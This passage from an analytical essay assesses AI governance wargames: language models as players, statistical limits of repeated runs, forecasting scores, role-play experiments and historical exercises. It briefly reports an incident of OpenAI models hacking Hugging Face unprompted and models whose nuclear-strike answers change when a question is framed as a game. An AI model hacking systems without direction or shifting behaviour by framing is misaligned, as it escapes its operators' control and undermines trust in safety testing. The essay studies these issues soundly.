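Some of these have already appeared in milder forms. Playing Russia, ChatGPT proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim, and one expert remarked that its logical, measured manner was not always typical of the Kremlin. When it explained its moves, it mostly described what they achieved, not why they were better than the alternatives. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. A model that repeats history in this way would be a poor guide to the first year of AGI, which has no precedent.

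Matlin and Riedl say such games should not inform policy, planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. For a simulated negotiation over an AI pause, it might include every prompt and ruling, the results with a different referee model, a comparison with human groups and a list of the decisions the game is allowed to inform. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends traditional wargaming practices, such as recording the judge's assumptions and rotating judges, for AI models that grade other models' work. The same practices would help in these games.

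Few human games about AI could pass such a test. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising did not record many of their rulings, yet their paper recommends policies. League and Dawson argue that we should compare AI players with human players, not with perfection, which seems fair. But there is a reason to be stricter with simulations, since a chart of 1,000 simulated games looks like data, and most people already know to treat one afternoon with 12 players as an anecdote.

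The demand also makes most sense when someone relies on the game's outcome. If a simulated run suggests that a treaty has no procedure for reporting stolen models, a lawyer can check by reading the treaty, and the policy then rests on what the lawyer finds rather than on the simulation.

### Cohen's doubts

In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever be able to run a matrix game, in which players argue about whether an action succeeds, the way a professional does. Wargames are meant to model human decisions, and language models lack many of the things that shape those decisions, such as a grudge against the facilitator or a favourite among the other players. They forget differently from people and draw on more information than any official can remember. Cohen also doubts that they would keep secrets or obey the rules, citing an incident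 in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without direction from anyone.

The case for the tools rests on the limits of human games. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that the current system of military wargaming can't repeat or expand games fast enough to prepare leaders for crises involving AI. League and Dawson write that experiments can't fully control human players' moods and backgrounds, while organisers can specify what a simulated player knows and believes.

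Sentinel counts forgetting as a defect of human games, while Cohen counts it as part of what a game should model. The two views suit different goals. Players who forget nothing are better for producing a long list of possible responses to a stolen AI model, but finding out whether a cabinet would remember to call its allies requires players who might forget.

The worry about secrets is easier to deal with, at least inside a game, because software can give each simulated player only its own briefing, which leaves it nothing else to reveal. Grudges are harder. An organiser can write one into a persona, but the older models that Lamparth and colleagues tested behaved much the same whether they were playing pacifists or sociopaths. The Snow Globe team found that larger models often capture personas better, so "ever" may prove too strong. So far, though, nobody seems to have shown that a simulated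 cabinet argues, sulks and compromises like a real one, and Cohen is right that a matrix game is mostly for bringing out that behaviour.

### A thousand runs of one model

Suppose that 60% of human groups in a game would deploy a risky AI when a rival is close behind, and that one language model does so in 85% of its runs. The table shows what organisers would find on average, with a 95% margin of error.

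| Games | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with people | 60% | 39% to 81% |
| 20 with the model | 85% | 69% to 100% |
| 1,000 with the model | 85% | 83% to 87% |

The estimate from the thousand simulated games is the most precise, but it is off by 25 percentage points, while the 20 human games produce a wide range that includes the true value. League and Dawson compare the model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, because repeating the measurement doesn't reveal either one.

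Using several models helps a little. Statisticians would count *n* runs of one model as about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent observations, where *ρ* is the share of all variation that comes from differences between models. If *ρ* is 0.1, a thousand runs of one model count as about ten independent observations, and 200 runs of each of five models count as about 48. But these are observations of language models in general. If all the models learned from similar text, they may share a bias that adding more of them won't reveal.

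Organisers also can't assume that different models' biases cancel out. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones who changed their opinions after a structured discussion. GPT-5.1's simulations wrongly showed discussion making people more hostile, Gemini's exaggerated its effects by a factor of five to seven, and DeepSeek's showed no effect. An average of these results would depend mostly on which models the researchers included.

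The paper recommends starting with a small human sample, giving simulated people the same briefing and comparing the results on each question. Researchers should reject a model that gets the direction of an effect wrong, but if it only overstates the size, they can scale its estimate down. For the back channel between Washington and Beijing, this would mean playing perhaps 40 games with people, then using models to explore variations only if they reproduce the effect found in those games. Even then, the models may be wrong about other questions, such as nationalisation.

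It's also worth checking that a model can follow the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested models in a simplified race to develop AI. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but did much worse at tracking the changing state of play. Showing it a correct calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%. If a model like this takes a dangerous shortcut, it may have lost track of who was ahead. Stronger models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but better arithmetic won't solve the problem the paper's title points to, that people vary more than models in how they play.

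### When AI systems are the real actors

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames study how people think. They accept that researchers can learn about the models from these games. League and Dawson agree that model-only games reveal far more about models than about people, but they want to widen the definition of a wargame because AI systems will increasingly advise decision-makers and may make some decisions themselves.

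If a government plans to use a certain model to advise its crisis committee, researchers need repeated runs of that model, because each run is an observation of the adviser. Used this way, Payne's games are evidence of what three models might recommend under pressure, even if presidents don't think like those models. Matlin and Riedl also think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions, although passing such a test would not prove an agent safe.

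Researchers can also test the rules AI agents work under. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) put three agents in a simple game where the only possible loss was elimination, and kept everything the same except the rule for who bears the consequences. It tested seven models and found that the rule affected how safely they behaved. A company that lets AI agents share its computing power could use the same method to compare rules before adopting one. However, real agents might communicate or form coalitions, which the agents in the experiment couldn't do.

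The results apply only to the version of the model tested. Companies update their models, sometimes in the middle of a study, so League and Dawson want researchers to store copies locally. Researchers can then use only models they can download, which may not be the ones governments use. For the same reason, if a language model played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, the game would show only how a present-day model plays a superintelligence, which wouldn't settle how a real one would behave.

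The test also has to resemble the way the model will be used. Several of Touchent's nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game. A government that tested its AI adviser only in games might not discover until a crisis that the adviser won't answer.

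## Do games predict? Forecasts, role-play experiments and past exercises

Suppose the US government takes over an AI company in 12 of 20 runs of a game. Whether this suggests a 60% chance of a real takeover depends on how well the players stand in for the people who would make the real decision. Researchers have tested role-play on small disputes whose outcomes they already knew, and it did surprisingly well. The record is much harder to interpret for large subjects such as wars, pandemics and AI.

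### Scoring a forecast

Unlike a forecast, which gives the probability of an event that people can later check, a run of a game produces one sequence of events, and nobody knows how probable that sequence was.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Congress will require a kill switch on advanced AI by the end of 2027. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Congress does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

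Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, they can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to everything. A single score mostly reflects luck, but an average over a hundred questions is a reasonable measure of skill.

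Now suppose that Congress passes the same law in the third turn of a game, after hackers use AI to shut down a power grid. The run gives no probability to put into the formula, and entering 100% would be unfair to the organisers, who never claimed to be certain.

A whole run is even harder to score. If it has ten steps, each with a 70% chance given the steps before it, the full sequence has a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A run's failure to come true is therefore weak evidence against the game, even if every step was likely. A run with 30 events will also contain a few that resemble later news, whoever designed it.

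Organisers who run a game many times can count outcomes, as in the example of 12 takeovers in 20 runs, and could even score the resulting 60% as a forecast. But the figure depends on the rules and the starting situation, and a small change to the dice odds for nationalisation might turn 12 takeovers into 18. Many AI games also begin with an event that may never happen. If China never steals the AI model whose theft opens the AI Futures Project's exercise, the players' response can't be compared with a real outcome.

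A game could still produce scorable forecasts. The organisers could ask players for probabilities after the debrief, ask the same questions of people who had only read the briefing, and compare the two groups' scores a year later. This would test whether playing makes people better forecasters, which is a more modest claim than saying the run itself was a prediction.

Forecasting was never the main purpose of games. *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974), a RAND paper on the use of games in forecasting, cites a list of six basic purposes for them. Forecasting is one of eight applications listed under one of those purposes. Brewer thought free-form games were the hardest kind to control technically but the most likely to produce new insights.

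### AI 2027 as a story and as a forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, and readers often confuse it with its authors' forecast. In the scenario, AGI arrives in 2027, which the AI Futures Project called "something like our mode", the single most likely outcome. The authors' medians, the dates by which each thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The mode and the median can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 85% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. A story has to pick one date, so it can't convey this uncertainty.

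The authors' forecasts have changed since the story came out in April 2025, but the story's date has not. By that November, Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030, about two years later than at publication. In spring 2026, after rapid progress in AI coding, the project moved its forecasts earlier again. The title the authors chose encourages critics to score them on the story's date, but that date was not their forecast.

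Some of the predictions in the story's footnotes are easier to check. One was that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 75% that August, so the forecast was roughly ten points too high for its date, although later models did better. We can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident, because they didn't state a range or probability.

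The project also points out that Kokotajlo wrote a less detailed scenario in 2021 that anticipated the rise of chatbots, wide-ranging export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. This is a good reason to take his views seriously. But the project compiled this list of successes itself, and the scenario was one person's written forecast, so its success isn't evidence that tabletop exercises improve predictions.

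### Students who role-played real disputes

In 1975, Syria dammed the Euphrates and began to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to talk. Iraq could have declared war or bombed the dam, or Syria could have released more water. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, disguised the names and had ten groups of students role-play the meeting. In nine of the groups, Syria released more water, as it did in reality.

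This was one of eight real disputes in Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The study extended Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, which describes the procedure. Each student read a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. The groups then met, usually for less than an hour, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. At the end they matched their decision to one on a short list. Other students read the same material and chose the most likely decision without playing, and game theorists did so by email. (Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide.)

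The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players may strike over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
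| Managers decide whether to build new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria argue over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students using their judgement, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally accurate, this would happen about once in 256 times. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight disputes, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three.

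Green's first paper reports somewhat different averages of 64% for role-play, 37% for game theorists and 28% for judgement. It included a sixth dispute, about a drug company's board deciding what to do about a harmful product. The game theorists were right 84% of the time on that dispute, slightly more often than the role-players. Green later left it out because no one represented the consumers, so there was no interaction to simulate. Without it, the game theorists' average in the first study falls to 28%.

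J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School began this line of research, and the role-play results for four of the first six disputes came from his earlier work. He wrote on the school's site, Knowledge at Wharton, that in decades of work on forecasting he had never seen a method produce such large improvements. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected the methods to be. Contrary to the results, their median guesses were higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

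The two researchers also tested whether imagining the other side's point of view was enough. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 less experienced students thought carefully about each party's role in nine disputes and then predicted the decisions. They were right 31% and 33% of the time, respectively, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Groups that role-played the same disputes were right 60% of the time. This suggests that the interaction itself adds information, which is useful to know when deciding whether to hold a game or send participants a briefing.

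Experts can also improve their forecasts by listing similar past disputes and checking how they ended. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis, reports 45% accuracy for this method. The method was less accurate than role-play but needs no players.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments compare role-play with predictions by game theorists, which isn't quite a comparison with game theory, because Green saw no evidence that the experts had built formal models. He wrote to 558 people in the field and received predictions from 21, who were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Those who spent longer or had more experience were no more accurate, but none worked on a problem the way a consultant would with a client and a month to work on it.

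Commentators on the first study suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better. In response, Green added three disputes of types that game theorists had tried to predict. The experts did better on these, averaging 39%, but role-play averaged 63%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the biases in the first study favoured game theory. Armstrong may be right, but he had supplied much of the data, so he was hardly neutral.

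The list of possible decisions is a more serious concern. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute was over, so they knew which decision it had to include. In at least two disputes, Green also drew the role-players' attention to the options before they began. Real negotiators have no such list, and students who see only three possible endings may steer towards one of them. Five people later compared the options with what had happened, and most thought that in three disputes no option matched completely.

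An author who knows how a dispute ended may also describe it in a way that makes that outcome seem natural. This probably can't explain the main result, since the students who used only their judgement read the same descriptions and did little better than chance. Any hints in the descriptions would have had to help only the people who talked to each other.

Eight disputes is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and he chose ones that were easy to find information about. Still, the advantage of role-play is large and appears in every dispute. Green's role-players were mostly students, yet they predicted what diplomats, managers and union officials had done. This counts against the common assumption that players should be experienced. Bloomfield, quoted on the wargaming blog A Horse of Peas, thought that having inexperienced people play decision-makers was very useful for teaching but of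 little use for policy.

### From one meeting to a decade of AI

Each of Green's groups had to predict one decision. A game about AI governance involves a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. If role-play predicts each decision correctly 62% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get five in a row right only 9% of the time. Errors may also grow, because after one wrong prediction the players are responding to a situation that differs from the real one.

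The students also had a lot of relevant experience. Most people have wanted more money or felt undervalued by a manager, and the descriptions told the students what each side wanted. Players in AI governance games have less to draw on, since nobody has been president of a country whose leading AI company has just automated its own research. A player in the role of an AI may not even share its basic motives.

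Much of what matters in an AI game depends on the technology rather than on anyone's decisions. Students role-playing a negotiation can show how a union will react to an offer, but not how soon a model will learn to find security flaws or whether a safety test will detect deception. Those answers come from the facilitator or the rules. Green's method doesn't test the accuracy of those answers, since his disputes contained no such questions.

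Role-play might predict the outcome of a narrow problem. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an AI company will accept weekly inspections, accept them with conditions or go to court. The parties know each other, the decision is a month away, and someone can write down their interests. Twenty groups of students could play the meeting in an afternoon, and the company's decision would show within weeks whether the most common result was right. A few dozen tests like this would reveal more about how well role-play predicts decisions in AI governance than running more games that end with superintelligence.

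### The Sigma games and Vietnam

An accurate game may not persuade anyone. Green describes a New Zealand power company whose executives role-played their competitors in a newly divided electricity market. The executives ignored the players' behaviour because it was so far from what they thought sensible. One of the company's managers later said the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

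The best-known case in government is the series of Sigma games, which senior American officials played in the Pentagon between 1962 and 1967. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). The players included McGeorge Bundy, the National Security Advisor, and General Curtis LeMay.

In every game, the American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and the bombing failed. The director of a 1964 game concluded that the North could probably withstand any air and commando raids South Vietnam could then carry out, and still keep up the pressure. In the 1962 game, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident led to open American involvement, the team playing the communist side said it wanted to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid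 losing. The report warned that American troops sent into such a situation "will be there for some time".

The forecast was broadly right, and it came from several games with different players and scenarios. But the teams kept choosing the same strategy, so the games were much better evidence about bombing than about the alternatives, and couldn't show whether withdrawing early or negotiating would have gone better. The American players also seem to have underestimated how much public opinion would matter, a possibility the organisers raised in 1966. Phrases such as "for some time" are also easy to match with a long war afterwards, because they contain no date or probability.

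Some players changed their minds. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air strikes on the North when a recent game had shown that they didn't work. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought they put human emotion above rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

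Ball was right about Vietnam, but he treated the game as proof in his question. LeMay's complaint was reasonable, because a game's organisers decide what bombs achieve. The officials could have settled it with evidence from outside the game, such as how much the North's economy depended on targets that aircraft could destroy.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise involving federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, travellers spread a new influenza virus from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The organisers projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalisations and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The *New York Times* published the draft after-action report in March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading through the country.

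The exercise closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic, but the most striking similarities were written into the scenario beforehand. The organisers chose a respiratory virus from China because experts had worried about one for years, and the scenario also specified the number of deaths. That number matched the US toll from COVID-19 in May 2021, about 586,000, but a year later the toll had passed a million.

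The participants' behavior during the exercise is better evidence. Agencies were unsure who was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and officials gave conflicting guidance on closing schools. The report also warned that the country couldn't quickly manufacture enough protective equipment. All of these problems returned in 2020. The participants were using their own agencies' procedures, the same ones they would use in a real pandemic.

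The exercise was less useful where the real virus differed from influenza. An established industry already made influenza vaccines, and laboratories knew how to test for the disease, so officials planning for it had little reason to rehearse a failure of test kits. In February 2020, the first coronavirus test kits from the Centers for Disease Control were faulty, and the country lost weeks in which it could have been tracing cases.

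The government had only a few months to act on the findings. In September 2019, President Trump signed an order to modernise influenza vaccines, but the confusion over leadership and the shortage of equipment remained when the coronavirus arrived. It's hard to say how much of this was neglect, since no department could have rebuilt the supply of masks by January.

People remember Sigma and Crimson Contagion because events like those they simulated later happened. Suppose governments hold 100 exercises, each about a different disaster with a 3% chance of happening within a few years. On average, about three exercises will look prophetic even if the organisers have no special insight. To judge whether exercises anticipate events, researchers would need a list of exercises made before anyone knew which disasters would happen, including those about attacks and epidemics that never came.

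### A technology tree that ran fast

Intelligence Rising's technology tree seems to be a different kind of success, because its deliberately fast pace matched events more closely than its designers' median estimates did.

By the designers' own estimates, the game's date had a fairly good chance of turning out closer to the truth than their median. Suppose their median for some breakthrough was 20 years and the game reached it in 12. The game's date would be closer if the breakthrough came within 16 years. The designers thought there was a 50% chance that it would come within 20, so the chance of its coming within 16 was somewhat lower, perhaps 40%. An outcome with a 40% chance is weak evidence that the tree contained any special insight. It more clearly shows that the designers' original estimates, like those of many experts, were too slow.

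A game can also get the speed of change right but misidentify its cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that when they designed the game in 2019, they saw top researchers gathering at DeepMind and attracting others, so they made discoveries bring in more talent. OpenAI and Anthropic then became serious competitors, and computing power became the main thing separating the leaders from the rest. Players could still learn that advantages in AI tend to grow. But the core rules had no separate score for computing power, so a government team couldn't use the scores to compare the effects of limiting chip exports and giving researchers visas.

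Companies also now build AI agents by training language models through trial and error, which combines two lines of research that the tree keeps separate. This doesn't make the tree bad for teaching, but anyone treating it as a forecast should score all of it, including the parts that proved less accurate.

### Why a good story seems likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The typical answers, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

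An invasion and a break in relations together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone, because every future with both events includes the break. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the break and makes it easier to picture. A tabletop exercise is full of such reasons, because players spend hours explaining how each event leads to the next.

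Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' predictions for decades, reported a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, they gave higher probabilities to so many different futures that the total was well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to other points of view, who were usually the better forecasters.

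Organisers of AI games could easily check for this. Suppose that after a debrief, players on average give a 40% chance to an international pause, 45% to a race that ends in disaster, 35% to a race that ends well and 30% to slow progress. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the estimates add up to 150%, so some of them must be too high.

Someone who had never considered the theft of an AI model might reasonably raise their estimate of its likelihood from 1% to 20% after seeing in a game how it could happen. To separate this kind of learning from the effect of a vivid story, organisers could start many groups in the same situation and roll a die to choose each group's ending, either a war or a treaty. If players who saw the war end up more worried about war than players who saw the treaty, the difference comes from the story, because the die roll contains no information about the world.

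Vividness also affects what governments do. According to PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution site, senior officials often rely on lessons from games they have played, and realistic games can persuade them more than laboratory results. Washingtonian reported that a 1998 White House game about bioterrorism so impressed President Clinton that he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. He had also been reading a novel about a biological attack. The money may have been well spent, but he could not learn from either the game or the novel how likely an attack was. The Sigma games had at least as many important players but much less effect, perhaps because their message was unwelcome.

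### The argument inside RAND

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about the value of crisis games in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant.

A Horse of Peas (2007) summarizes Levine's criticisms of games. He worried that players would come to regard a plausible scenario as a probable one, an effect that psychologists measured years later. He also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", meaning that the scenarios depart from real events and the players differ from the leaders they represent. He doubted that games with both defects could produce even useful hypotheses. He also warned that if a report words a game's result like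 a policy conclusion, people will probably read it as one.

Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied that games can do something an analyst can't. He reserved the word "game" for exercises with at least two groups, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Such groups can misread a signal, make a threat that nobody notices or reach an understanding without saying so. He compared an analyst to an artist who hides a face in a drawing and, already knowing where it is, has to show the drawing to someone else to judge how hard the face is to find. He wrote in a 1987 essay that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, 2020).

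This argument supports playing games much more than it supports believing their outcomes. If a Chinese team takes an American safety pause for a trick, the American team learns that its message was ambiguous and could rewrite it the same day, but it doesn't learn how likely Beijing is to make the same mistake.

Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by arguing that a designer could get a reasonable scenario for three or four years ahead by starting from current newspapers and adding only the equipment expected by then. Because old quarrels last, he expected in 1964 that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute over Cyprus would continue, and both did. He thought this way of planning was better than some others, such as refighting the last war, though he didn't claim it was perfect.

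Green's experiments, four decades later, bear on half of Levine's complaint. Role-players' decisions predicted those of real people surprisingly well, at least in a single dispute with real history behind it. The other half is still a problem for AI games. Jones's recipe works when new equipment enters an otherwise unchanged dispute, but advanced AI might change who has power and what they disagree about, and could become a party to the dispute.

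Rubel (2006) takes a position between the two in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks knowledge is valid if it helps solve problems. To do that, it must indicate what might cause what, so it is predictive to that extent. But thousands of accidents also affect a war, so a game can never be truly predictive. He calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and potential causal links.

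He builds on the work of John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much is unknown about them. In some, only the odds are uncertain, as when a navy searches for a submarine. In others, the outcome depends on an opponent's choices. In the least understood, nobody can even list the important elements. Hanley thought games suited these last problems because both are loosely structured. Edward Parson makes a similar case for games, which RAND's analysts draw on in the Day After series. AI governance seems to be one of these least understood problems. But the outcome of a game about such a problem is hard to trust, because the designers can't know what they have left out.

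Rubel also describes errors that come from the game itself, which he calls artifacts. If an umpire uses the wrong table to work out the damage from a missile, every later decision rests on a false result. Rubel accepts the fog of war as an excuse for such errors only if the designers had planned for that kind of confusion, though organisers are tempted to use it more widely because real commanders also get bad information. By his standard, if a facilitator in an AI game forgets that a company has finished its safety research and therefore rules that its system fails, the disaster is an artifact, even though real companies also lose track of research.

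Some lessons from games don't require such caution. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state's emergency agency learned that federal help wouldn't arrive after a disaster unless the agency formally requested it. The officials could confirm this by reading the rules, and it was true whether or not the disaster in the game ever happened.

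## How the games are designed, run and debriefed

Rubel's emergency officials could confirm their lesson by looking it up in the rules, but few lessons from a game are that easy to check. How far to trust the others depends on how the organisers designed the game, what the facilitator did during play and what people wrote down.

The table compares seven games on these points. One of them, The Endgame, is a megagame, a large game in which many teams play at once. D. Scott Phoenix designed it for AI executives at a conference and first tried it in Berkeley with about 40 people. AGIxAnimals is the game that animal advocates played in Warsaw in September 2025.

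| Game | Purpose | Length | Players | Who plays the AI | Freedom of action | Who settles results | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Teaching, with some strategic lessons | 4–5 hours | Usually 8–12 | Nobody; dice decide if it is safe | Two invented actions a turn, plus research from a chart | Facilitator and dice | Forms for 17 of 43 games, and facilitators' memories |
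| AI Futures Project's exercise | Exploring where fast AI progress could lead | 4–6 hours | 8–14 | One participant | Anything the role could plausibly do | Facilitator, sometimes with dice | Accounts by players |
| RAND's Day After AGI | Finding out what officials would need | 2 hours | 10–16 | Nobody; RAND writes its actions beforehand | Discussion and a recommendation | Nobody | Notetakers and public reports |
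| International Crisis War Game | Testing cause and effect | About 3 hours | 580, in 115 teams | No AI in the game | 16 listed actions and a written plan | Nobody | Choices, plans and surveys |
| Snow Globe | Trying out AI players and assistants | Varies | People, models or both | Models can play any role | Any move a player can describe | A model, people or both | Written moves and results |
| AGIxAnimals | Testing one movement's strategies | 3 hours | 19 | No such role | Invented actions and negotiation | Apparently the facilitators | Public write-up and game materials |
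| The Endgame | A short experience for AI executives | 1.5 hours | About 40 | A team of three | Anything the game master allows | Game master | Accounts by players |

Most of the differences between the games follow from how much the players may invent, because someone has to rule on what they come up with. RAND and the organisers of the International Crisis War Game avoid such rulings by never working out what the players' decisions achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines wargames as requiring players' decisions to affect the course of events, so RAND's exercises wouldn't count.

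How well a game is recorded depends on its purpose. Researchers who want data collect it from every team, but a facilitator who mainly wants to teach has little reason to.

### Starting from the question

The Ministry of Defence's handbook lists eleven steps for designing an analytical game, and the scenario comes sixth. Designers first settle what question the game should answer, who will use the answer, what they need to observe and which data would show it. For a training game, they start instead with who needs the training and which decisions those people should practise. The handbook also repeats advice from 1966 by Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who found it better to design a game for either analysis or training, though it may turn out to serve both.

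*The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, a newer guide from the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, includes a check on whether a game can address the question. "Would Washington share safety research with Beijing after a theft?" passes because the answer depends on people's choices, but "When will AI automate AI research?" fails because the players' decisions won't reveal the answer.

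Designers then decide what to fix. Players should control whatever the game is meant to study, and the organisers should fix most of the rest. In The Endgame, the organisers fixed very little. The game had no resources, so players couldn't tell whether they were allowed to build chip factories in the Texas desert, or whether they could also do something else in the same turn. A game designer who played it has proposed a successor that would limit teams with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Limits force players to choose, but deciding how much of each resource an action requires also means making assumptions about the world. If a chip factory requires the same resources as a training run, the designer has already decided a good deal about how countries will compete.

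Roles need similar care. The Endgame originally had an EU team, but its players apparently found little to do, and Phoenix dropped it. The essay suggests including more states, because a game with only the United States and China seems to presuppose a conflict between them. Three people played the entire public, and they complained for two rounds before trying to overthrow the US government. In the proposed successor, a crowd of spectators would play the public and could vote or found companies. Some players also weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful model.

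The starting date and pace determine which decisions players get to make. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, from the Irregular Warfare Center, describes a game about climate change, new weapons and sovereignty that began five years in the future and jumped forward another ten years halfway through. A jump like this lets players see the long-term effects of their decisions in an afternoon. But the organisers have to decide what happened in between, and if they decide that a treaty lapsed, for example, the players can't choose whether to keep it.

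A sponsor who already has an answer in mind can distort all of these choices. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles that commissioned a game at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with part of General Dynamics. The team concluded that a different partner would be better. The head of FMC made them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the result stayed the same. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was a dumb idea, an employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss." The replays made the result more convincing because it survived changes the sponsor had hoped would overturn it. The replays would have been worthless if he had stopped at the first one that favoured General Dynamics.

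Designers also need to test a game before running it with its intended players. The organisers of AGIxAnimals first ran the AI Futures Project's exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. They then ran it at another event with a new scenario about animals, and revised it again before Warsaw.

### Would a treaty between the United States and China survive?

This question is too broad to play, so the organisers have to narrow it. For example, the game might begin just after both governments have agreed not to train any AI model above a certain size for three years. The organisers could then decide that the treaty has survived if, after six half-year turns, neither government has withdrawn or secretly broken the limit.

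The designers fix the text of the treaty, the pace of AI progress and what inspectors can see. Players decide how to use their country's computing power, what to tell the other side and whether to accuse it or withdraw. Each of the two countries has a government team and a company that wants the treaty's limit lifted. The teams sit in separate rooms because neither government could look inside the other's data centres. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy used a similar restriction in its games about submarine attacks. Players commanding escort ships could see the board only through a screen, and the organisers hid the submarines' tracks.

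Nobody gets points for building the banned model or for keeping the treaty alive. Each turn, every government fills in the same form to allocate its computing power, with a blank line for other projects. A team that wants to cheat can use that line. Facilitators in Intelligence Rising ask teams whether they would like to cheat, but nobody does so in this game.

The organisers still need a rule for detecting cheating. Suppose a secret training project takes four turns, and experts estimate that inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it in the first. Organisers could reasonably handle the later turns in at least two ways. Under a fresh-chance rule, inspectors have another 30% chance each turn, because new satellite images arrive and more people learn the secret. Under a hidden-site rule, the first roll applies to all four turns, because inspectors who have missed a well-hidden site once will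 keep missing it.

Let a finished secret project be worth 1 to the cheater, getting caught −1, and complying 0.

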